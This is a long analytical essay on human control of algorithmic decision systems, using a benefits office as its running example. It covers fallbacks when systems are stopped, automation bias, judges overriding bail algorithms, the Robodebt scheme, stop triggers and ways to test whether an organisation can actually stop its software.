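Staff who no longer decide claims may get worse at deciding them. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (bowel examinations). After their clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, so a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

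Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 30.0 per cent after it. A small decline is still possible, but one as large as in Poland looks unlikely in this group. The comparison is inexact because the two studies counted different growths.

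*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation in aviation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Caseworkers might likewise remember how to fill in the forms but struggle with an unclear claim. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. How much they had still reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked, which is a reason to let caseworkers decide some claims from start to finish.

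New employees may never learn how the work was done before the system, and the old process tends to disappear as the office throws out its paper forms and stops updating the caseworkers' manual. *When is digital documentation at its best?* reports that Swedish operating-theatre nurses were unsure how to document care if their digital records stopped working.

Meanwhile, other organisations start to rely on the software's decisions. The housing department uses them to set rents, and schools use them to decide who gets free meals. Stopping the software now interrupts three services, two of which the benefits office doesn't run.

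### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people tend to discover such problems too late. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cars had become entrenched, meaning that so many other things depended on them that changing cars required changing those things too.

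Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct rather than rely on better forecasts. In such a decision, a mistake is quick and cheap to discover and does only minor damage, which is quick and cheap to repair. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* also describes his advice to keep several options open, to prefer low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, and to be wary of large installations that take years to build and need specialised infrastructure.

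The benefits office could follow this advice by giving the software only half the claims in its first year. Comparing the two halves would reveal mistakes early, and caseworkers would stay in practice. Cancelling the project would also be cheaper, because the old process would still exist. But the office would have to keep paying wages it had hoped to save.

Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on reversibility. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, and the unforeseen mistakes might turn out to be trivial. This is a good objection to making everything reversible regardless of cost, but a weaker one to preparing for a stop. Even without knowing what will go wrong with its software, the office can find out how many claims arrive each day and how soon claimants run out of money, and use this to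 estimate the damage from an outage before it buys anything.

### When stopping does harm

The most serious objection to requiring that a system always be stoppable is that a stop can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Hospitals have learned this from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays. These attacks are useful evidence because their timing has little to do with how ill the patients are.

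In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients discharged in the five weeks before, and checked the result against the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent. The abstract of the published version appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

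In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated rise in deaths depends heavily on which hospitals are used for comparison. Compared with other hospitals in the same state, the in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 per cent, which was only marginally significant. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36 per cent. Neither comparison found a similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving. Clinical staffing did not measurably change, which suggests that the hospitals treated fewer patients because they lacked computers rather than staff.

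The newest evidence is a review of 59 studies from 13 countries, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It identifies two groups at particular risk: patients who cannot wait for treatment, such as those with a stroke, and patients who depend on digital systems for routine treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it, such as people with diabetes or cancer. During attacks, some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and junior doctors trained entirely on digital systems struggled with paper.

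In one study in the review, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent at hospitals near the one under attack. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but they looked at all admitted patients, and deaths among a few cardiac arrest patients would barely change the total.

Some outages do no measurable harm. Another study in the review found no difference in deaths or length of stay between years with and without an attack. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day, but activity across the health service as a whole did not change significantly. Straw and colleagues warn that their review cannot estimate how common or severe the harms are. It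 probably misses some, because staff normally report harm through the same computers that an attack disables.

A deliberate stop should do less damage than ransomware, since a hospital can choose the moment, stop one system at a time and print the patient list first. Still, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that switching a system off is not always the cautious choice. Making a system impossible to switch off would not solve the problem, because attackers, power cuts and bankrupt suppliers would still stop it. The hospital needs another way to do the work whether or not the stop is deliberate.

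### Choosing a fallback

A fallback is the way an organisation does the work while the system is off. There are five main options.

| Fallback | What it costs to keep ready | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Regular practice, current instructions and access to case files | Decisions that need judgement, in numbers that staff can manage |
| A simpler rule | Updating and testing the rule, and more errors while it is in use | Routine decisions whose errors are cheap to correct later |
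| The earlier version | Storage, security updates and checks that it still works with current data | Faults that arrived with a recent update |
| A second supplier | A standing fee and regular test cases | Standardised work, such as blood tests or payments |
| Reduced service | Little money, but an agreed order of priority | Work of which a large part can safely wait |

At the benefits office, 40 caseworkers might spend one day a month deciding claims without the software, or 480 working days a year, which is roughly two full-time jobs. That time isn't entirely lost, because the caseworkers decide real claims and the office can compare their decisions with the software's. They also need written instructions. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians recalled the chaos of switching to paper without a defined protocol, and senior staff suggested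 action cards, which hospitals use in other major incidents.

A simpler rule could extend every expiring benefit by a month. If 1,200 of the 3,000 daily claims are renewals, and 3 per cent of those claimants (36 people) no longer qualify for their €500 a month, the rule costs €18,000 for each day it is in use. The office may recover some of that, and it still has to review the renewals later.

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. A second supplier may rent space in the same data centre as the first, and an earlier version may have been trained on the same wrong data. Caseworkers can do little if the files they need are inside the system that was switched off.

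### How long a stop can last

If 3,000 claims arrive each day and trained staff can decide 400, the backlog grows by 2,600 a day. If the software can handle 3,600 claims a day once it restarts, it can clear 600 old claims a day on top of the new ones.

| Length of stop | Backlog | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,600 | About 4 days |
| 5 days | 13,000 | About 22 days |
| 10 days | 26,000 | About 43 days |

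Without that spare capacity, the office would need extra staff to clear the backlog at all.

Staff should first decide the claims where waiting does most harm, regardless of when they arrived. Suppose 300 claimants a day have no money for food or rent and need an answer within a day, while the other 2,700 can wait ten days. Staff can decide all the urgent claims and use their remaining capacity for the 100 oldest of the others. Sorting all 3,000 claims at one minute each takes 50 staff hours a day, so the claim form should ask about urgent need in a way that anyone can check at a glance.

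The number of urgent claims determines whether the office can stop the software at all. If lack of practice cuts the staff's capacity from 400 claims a day to 250, the backlog grows by 2,750 a day instead of 2,600, which makes little difference. But from the first day, 50 people in urgent need go without an answer each day.

If staff can handle the urgent claims, the limit depends on everyone else. When the office takes the oldest claims first, people who applied at the start wait almost as long as the stop lasts. This gives a simple rule:

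longest stop = longest safe wait for the other cases − time needed to restart

The safe wait is ten days and a cautious restart takes three, so the office has seven days to repair the software. If the repair will take longer, the office needs a second fallback before the seven days are up.

When a system stops, some work can safely wait only as long as the samples it depends on last. On 3 June 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. Synnovis normally processed about 10,000 GP samples a day, but after the attack it could process at most 400, according to The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack*. It accepted only tests that doctors considered critical, yet still received far more than it could process. About 8,000 samples were waiting in its fridges, and it expected to discard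 most of them because the blood would have degraded.

In the first week of the Synnovis cyber incident, hospitals postponed 814 planned procedures, including 73 cancer treatments (NHS England, *Weekly Data*, 2024). Agreements with other NHS laboratories later increased the number of urgent tests available (NHS England, *Update on cyber incident clinical impact in south east London*, 2024). Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December, and more than 11,000 appointments were delayed in total (NHS England, *Synnovis cyber incident*, 2025). Blood samples cannot wait six months to be tested, so only other laboratories could replace the lost capacity.

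### From a switch to a safe state

The Code of Digital Ethics requires only that it always be possible to stop a system. A benefits office that switches off its software and stops paying anyone meets that requirement, but it is not in a safe state, because failing to pay people has consequences that nobody wants. Controllability should also require that stopping a system leave both the machine and the people who depend on its work in a safe state.

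For the office, this means the fallback must cover every urgent claim from the first day, and the longest safe stop must be at least as long as a serious repair is likely to take. The office can check both conditions before it installs the software. If either is not met, it should give the software fewer claims or pay for more fallback capacity. Where people depend on a system from minute to minute, as in intensive care, the fallback has to be working before anyone switches the system off.

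## Giving people the authority and ability to intervene

A benefits office with a working off switch and enough trained caseworkers can stop its software, but somebody still has to decide to do it. Research shows that people supervising algorithms are often poor at spotting a machine's mistakes. Most of that research concerns single decisions, however, and overriding one decision takes different knowledge from stopping the whole system.

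### Overriding a decision and stopping a system

To override a decision well, a caseworker has to judge that claim better than the software did. A good decision to stop the software depends on whether it is doing more harm than the fallback would, which someone can judge by looking at hundreds of decisions together, without knowing which of them are wrong.

Suppose a caseworker notices 60 per cent of the software's wrong decisions but also objects to 10 per cent of the right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims before and after a faulty update.

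| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions she objects to | 30 | 180 |
| Right decisions she objects to | 95 | 70 |
| All her objections | 125 | 250 |
| Wrong decisions left if every objection takes effect | 115 | 190 |

Before the update, her overrides raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 115, so the office would have good reason to take away her power to override. But her objections double when the software breaks, which is a clear sign that something is wrong. Someone who is bad at overriding can still help the office decide when to stop using the software, as long as she judges the claims for herself. If she starts to accept whatever the software suggests, she will raise few objections however bad it gets.

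### How well people override

Many governments require a person to oversee algorithmic decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. An official can technically comply with the first kind by approving every decision without reading it. The other two kinds depend on abilities that people mostly lack, according to the experiments Green reviews. For example, police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

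Green defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, so these findings are about overrides. If an algorithm is too flawed to trust without frequent overrides, Green recommends improving it or no longer using it.

Automation bias is one cause of poor override decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to fail to act when the software does not prompt them. A caseworker might reject a valid claim because the software recommended it, or overlook a family without food because the software did not mark their claim as urgent. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they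 viewed AI favourably.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School measured the first kind of error. They gave people logic puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. When participants consulted it and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer four times out of five. Access also made people more confident, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

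In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without a limit). In a third, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, but a separate study gives some reason to doubt that it was the money. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, payment raised accuracy only from 9 to 16 per cent, while people without AI reached 27 per cent.

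Puzzles differ from benefit claims, and Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". Experts doing their own work may be harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The wrong changes are about 7 per cent of all assessments. This cannot be compared directly with the earlier figure of four out of five, which is a share of only the wrong advice people received. Time pressure did not make wrong changes more common, but it made the experts' errors larger.

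People can also ignore an algorithm and still absorb its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* announced the Centre's full report in January 2025. The researchers asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, one had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

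The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Those without AI slightly favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. The biased AI's weak influence was enough to reverse the preference because it always pushed in the same direction. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

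In a similar American experiment, people resisted the AI's bias only when it was severe. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants with AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups. HR Dive reports that people given moderately biased recommendations showed the same preferences as the AI, and those given severely biased ones were only slightly less biased than the AI.

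### Judges who depart from the advice

The best evidence from real decisions comes from bail courts in a large American city, where an algorithm advised judges on whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied about 60 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Their legal task was to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

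It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the people lenient judges released to see roughly how those whom only strict judges would detain behave. They then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, and had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Matching the release rates matters because a judge who is stricter than the algorithm will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it.

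On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm seem to have made good use of information it lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. They also became stricter with other defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

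These judges worked in poor conditions for exercising judgement. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Judges with more time might do better, but the study cannot show whether they would.

Case-by-case review can also fail when the system changes. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised American immigration officers on whom to detain. On 5 June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and their supervisors cancelled out this small increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. Each officer saw one file at a time, but anyone who had counted the recommendations would have noticed the change within days.

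### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The scheme divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight.

A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, the government treated her as owing it money.

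The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). That is about A$2,000 per person. After a class action in 2020, the government zeroed all debts that relied on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Some of the harm was irreversible. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

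Stopping the scheme would have been technically easy. The department could have stopped sending notices and gone back to checking debts by hand, as its staff had done before 2015. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging would not be consistent with the law, but the Cabinet approved the plan in 2015 without hearing of this advice. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. He rejects that finding.

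In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's incomes. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the practice was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The scheme ended only in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion and a case was before the Federal Court.

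| Who | What they knew | What they could do | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | Many debts were wrong | Tell their managers | They had no power to halt the scheme |
| Government lawyers | Averaging lacked a legal basis | Give advice | Others could ignore the advice or leave it in draft |
| Tribunal members | Averaging could not prove a debt | Cancel the debt in front of them | They had no power over other debts, and these rulings were not public |
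| The Ombudsman | Many people had complained | Investigate and recommend changes | He could not order a stop, and the departments misled his office |
| Department heads and ministers | Public criticism and, in some cases, legal warnings | Halt the scheme on any day | They had promised savings and would have had to admit a serious mistake |

Each tribunal ruling was an override that corrected one person's debt, but the scheme carried on because nobody had to treat repeated overrides as a reason to stop it. The people with the clearest knowledge of the scheme couldn't stop it, and those who could had reasons not to examine it closely. Holmes also found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the missing legal basis from coming to light, which better information alone would not have fixed.

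The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme from continuing. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts all the Commission's 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and agrees that checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

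### The moral crumple zone

Putting one person in charge of stopping the system is an obvious remedy, but it can also give everyone else somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for cases in which people attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*). Matthias feared a responsibility gap, in which nobody is justly responsible. A moral crumple zone is almost the reverse, because somebody is unjustly held responsible.

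One example in *Memex* is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software had detected the pedestrian almost six seconds before the crash but kept misclassifying her, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had also chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

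Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they were not the ones who chose to use such an unreliable system.

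An organisation can check whether an employee controls a system or would only take the blame for it by asking what happens if she wants to stop it at three in the morning. If she has to wake a manager for permission, the manager has the control and should share the responsibility.

### Rules for the person with the switch

Darapaneni and colleagues describe oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Five rules cover most of the organisational design, although the evidence for them varies.

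Whenever the system is running, one named person should have the duty to decide whether to stop it and written authority to do so without asking permission. Robodebt shows why the duty matters as well as the authority, since several people could have halted the scheme but none was required to consider it. The evidence for this rule comes from cases like Robodebt rather than from experiments.

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the operator must stop the system, such as a set number of errors. With a trigger, the operator doesn't have to argue about whether things are bad enough to stop. To check for errors, the benefits office could have caseworkers decide a random 100 claims a week without seeing the software's answers, then compare their decisions with the software's. This would add little work, because the caseworkers already need to practise deciding claims.

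Suppose the software normally gets 2 per cent of claims wrong. If six errors in a week's sample trigger a stop, the office will stop the software needlessly about once every 15 months. If a fault raises the error rate to 10 per cent, the first full sample has a 94 per cent chance of triggering a stop. Requiring eight errors would reduce needless stops to about one every 20 years, but it would also reduce the chance of catching the fault in the first sample to 79 per cent. Some triggers should depend on a specific event rather than a count. If the Australian department had been required to pause averaging whenever a tribunal ruled against the practice and the department didn't appeal, Robodebt would have stopped in 2017.

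Written criteria for intervening do not ensure that people intervene. In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, Australian hospitals gave staff fixed criteria for calling an emergency team, such as very low blood pressure. Staff called the team more often than before, but for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later needed intensive care. These hospitals did not have significantly fewer deaths and other serious events than hospitals without such teams. Written criteria therefore need an automatic alarm or, where stopping the system is safe, an automatic stop.

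**Time and information.** In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, combining feedback with incentives doubled how often people rejected wrong advice. The evidence for giving people more time is weaker. In the second experiment, people without a time limit were more accurate but no less likely to follow a wrong answer, so an office that gives its caseworkers more time per claim should not expect them to become more sceptical. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. All of this evidence concerns single decisions. To decide whether to stop a system, the operator mainly needs aggregate figures, such as this week's error rate and number of complaints, and an estimate of the consequences of an hour without the system.

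People with the authority to stop a system need protection when they make an honest mistake. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the software has a serious fault. A needless stop would cost the office €20,000, and leaving a real fault until morning would cost €200,000. The expected cost is 0.7 × €20,000 = €14,000 for stopping and 0.3 × €200,000 = €60,000 for waiting, so the engineer should stop the software. But if the director reprimands people for needless stops and never for waiting, the engineer will probably wait.

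Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides indirect evidence that the prospect of blame affects people's decisions. Bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and in borderline cases a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks judges may expect less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation, because they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. An operator who stops a system has no such protection unless the employer provides it. The protection should be in writing and apply to anyone who had reasonable grounds for concern, even if the system turns out to have been working properly.

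Putting operators under more pressure is not a substitute for giving them the authority and ability to intervene. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

If the operator does nothing, someone else must be able to act. The office could require the operator to make a written decision within two hours of a trigger, after which the power to stop the system passes to a second person. If each of them fails to act in one emergency out of five, both will fail in one out of 25, provided that their failures are independent. They may well fail together if both report to a director who has promised savings from the software. The immigration supervisors and the Australian checks suggest that the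 second person should work outside the operator's chain of command, see the original data and have the power to order a stop. These cases show how a backup decision-maker can fail, which is weaker evidence than a test of an arrangement that works.

### Does human intervention make decisions worse?

The judges' results support the serious objection that people who interfere with a good algorithm usually make its decisions worse. The objection is strongest when the algorithm works well on the kind of case in question, success is easy to measure, and the people overriding it have little information that it lacks. It is weaker when they have relevant information of their own. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

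An organisation can find out whether its staff's overrides improve decisions by recording them and checking how they turn out. It can then reserve the power to override for staff whose changes improve decisions, as those of the top 10 per cent of judges did. If nobody's changes do, it may be right to abolish routine overrides, though people affected by a decision still need a way to appeal. Poor overrides are not a reason to remove the power to stop the system. The caseworker with too many objections would lose the power to override under this policy, but the office would still want to count her objections.

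The research on judges also compares them with an algorithm in working order, which the city had developed on local defendants and updated several times. A judge who is worse than that tool may still be much better than the same tool after a faulty update. Inaccuracy is also not the only reason to stop a system. Robodebt would have been unlawful even if it had calculated every average correctly.

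If a court trusted its algorithm enough to end overrides, the power to stop the algorithm would become more important, because judges could no longer correct individual decisions. The city in the study used this power in March 2020. The pandemic had ended the interviews with defendants that were part of its risk assessments, and the city temporarily stopped using the algorithm. The finding that 90 per cent of its judges did worse than the algorithm gives no reason to think the pause was a mistake.

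## Checking whether an organisation has control

An organisation can name an operator, set triggers and write a fallback plan without learning whether any of them would work in an emergency. To find out, it can question its staff or give them tasks and see whether they succeed. Merck KGaA relies on questions and has published its method. Tasks take more effort but give much better evidence.

### The Principle-at-Risk Analysis

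*The Principle-at-Risk Analysis (PaRA)* (Nemat, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a questionnaire that the company developed to prepare the meetings of its outside advisory panel. The panel meets at least four times a year, so it has little time to work out which principles a case involves.

The analysis begins when a business unit brings a question to the company's digital ethics office. The office's staff collect details of the technology, the business model, the customers and likely future developments. They then write a problem statement, which must describe a single ethical issue specifically enough for the company to act on it. Other departments handle questions that turn out to be purely legal.

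Next, the staff answer 45 basic questions, three about each of the Code's 15 subsidiary principles. The company derived these questions from the Code's short guidelines. If a principle gets two "yes" answers, it counts as affected, and the staff answer three or four detailed questions about it, based on the Code's longer definitions. The principle counts as at risk if they answer "yes" to at least one question out of three, or at least two out of four, and they have to explain each "yes". At both stages they can also flag a principle by hand when it falls below the threshold.

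The tool then generates a report containing the problem statement, the principles affected and at risk, the explanations and a full list of questions and answers. The panel uses the report to structure its discussion and makes recommendations, which the business does not have to follow.

The published case concerns Syntropy, the health data partnership with Palantir. The question was whether Syntropy should "care about the comprehensibility of consent" when hospitals and research organisations collect the consent and Syntropy does not audit how they do it. The analysis found four principles at risk: privacy, literacy, accountability and comprehensibility. The panel advised Syntropy to check its partners' standards for consent and data security and to work with patient groups. By the time the paper appeared, Syntropy was drafting procedures for vetting partners, and a patient representative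 was attending the panel's sessions on medical topics.

The case shows that non-binding advice can have an effect. It is weak evidence for the questionnaire, because nobody compared the panel's discussion with one held without the questionnaire, and three of the six authors worked for the company or its American digital business. Controllability was not among the principles at risk, so the case doesn't show how well the method detects a loss of control.

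### How a system that nobody can stop gets through

The following questions are constructed from the wording of the Code and are not the company's own. The basic ones follow the short guideline on controllability, in which Merck KGaA promises to keep control, to ensure that people can always intervene and to fight paternalistic effects:

1. Could the project weaken the company's control over its data?
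2. Could people be unable to intervene in the algorithmic system?
3. Could the data or the system have paternalistic effects?

The detailed ones follow the longer definition:

1. Is there any data whose location or readers the company does not know exactly?
2. Is the system too complex for people to change?
3. Could there be a time when nobody can stop the system?

Suppose a bank knows where all its lending data is and who can read it, can retrain its model, and never refuses a loan for the applicant's own good. But the software runs on a supplier's machines, and nobody can stop it at weekends. Of the three basic questions, the staff answer "yes" only to the one about intervention. That is below the threshold for moving on to the detailed questions, where a single "yes" would have counted as a risk to controllability.

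Rewording the questions can change the result without making the software any easier to stop. If the first basic question also covered control over systems, as the guideline does, the staff would probably answer "yes" twice. If the detailed question about data were split into one about location and one about access, there would be four detailed questions, and a system that fails only on stopping would no longer count as at risk, even if it reached the detailed questions.

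Nemat and colleagues concede that the basic threshold can miss a principle that is severely affected in only one respect. They argue that the guidelines are so general that most principles would appear affected without this threshold, and they rely on staff to flag the exceptions. Relying on staff is a weak safeguard, because a questionnaire is most useful to people who haven't already seen the problem.

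A better repair is to make some questions decisive, so that a "yes" to any one of them is enough to mark a principle as affected. Vehicle inspectors treat brakes this way, so a car that cannot stop fails however good its lights are. The extra work would be modest. If staff answer "yes" to 40 per cent of the basic questions, independently of one another, making only the question about intervention decisive would add controllability to the affected principles in about one project in seven. On the same assumption, making every basic question decisive would mark about 12 of the 15 principles as affected in a typical project, compared with about 5 under the present rule.

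For the many projects that never reach the panel, Merck KGaA has a semi-automated scoring system, the Digital Ethics Check, which employees can use without training in ethics. The company says that every new project in its life science business has gone through the check since January 2024, and that it extended the check to human resources and digital health in 2025. If the score adds up points for different risks, a project with no way to stop its system could still get a low risk score because its other risks are low. The company planned to define metrics in 2026 for monitoring the check's progress. A count of completed checks would show how widely employees use it, but not whether anyone can stop the systems they have scored.

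Even a perfect questionnaire records only what staff believe. An engineer who wrongly thinks the system's stop function works will answer incorrectly in good faith. Nemat and colleagues designed their questionnaire to guide ethical discussion, not to inspect systems.

### Five tests

The Code recommends a more practical check for reliability, which is to run planned queries regularly and see whether a system performs as promised. An organisation can test its control in the same spirit with five tasks:

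- find one person's data within a set time;
- list everyone who can read a chosen file;
- make a change to a system and undo it;
- stop the system without warning, and time it;
- work for a day on the fallback.

Someone outside the team that runs the system should choose the person, file, change and hour for the test. If the team chooses, it will tend to pick ones it knows well. The organisation should also set the pass marks beforehand, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

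To judge a search for one person's data, the tester needs to know what the staff should find. One way is to become a customer under an invented name and record every form, call and e-mail. This test shows whether the missing stores matter when a real person asks for their data, which the estimate of how many stores are missing cannot show. A single success is weak evidence, because a method that misses something for one customer in ten will still pass nine times out of ten. Twenty searches would have an 88 per cent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9^20).

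The list of a file's readers should include every account that can actually open it, so the tester compares the list with the log and tries to open the file from accounts that are not on the list. Even if 50 randomly chosen unlisted accounts all fail to open the file, as many as 6 per cent of the other unlisted accounts might still be able to.

To test whether staff can change the system, the tester should choose a change that requires retraining, because moving a threshold back and forth shows only that they can adjust a setting. After making the change, the staff compare the results with a written prediction, then restore the old version and run the same cases again.

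Stopping a system without warning reveals problems that a planned stop can hide, such as an engineer having lost the password. It can also do harm, so a few managers should know about it beforehand and staff should be ready to handle urgent cases. Netflix, for example, has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random and check that films keep playing. A hospital should not do this with ventilators in use, but it can test the stop on a spare machine with no patient attached.

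A day on the fallback is the most disruptive check, because the work is slower and people have to wait. The organisation can limit the delay by keeping the software running in the background and hiding its decisions from the caseworkers. In the evening, it releases the software's decisions on all the cases the caseworkers didn't reach.

### Verification and validation

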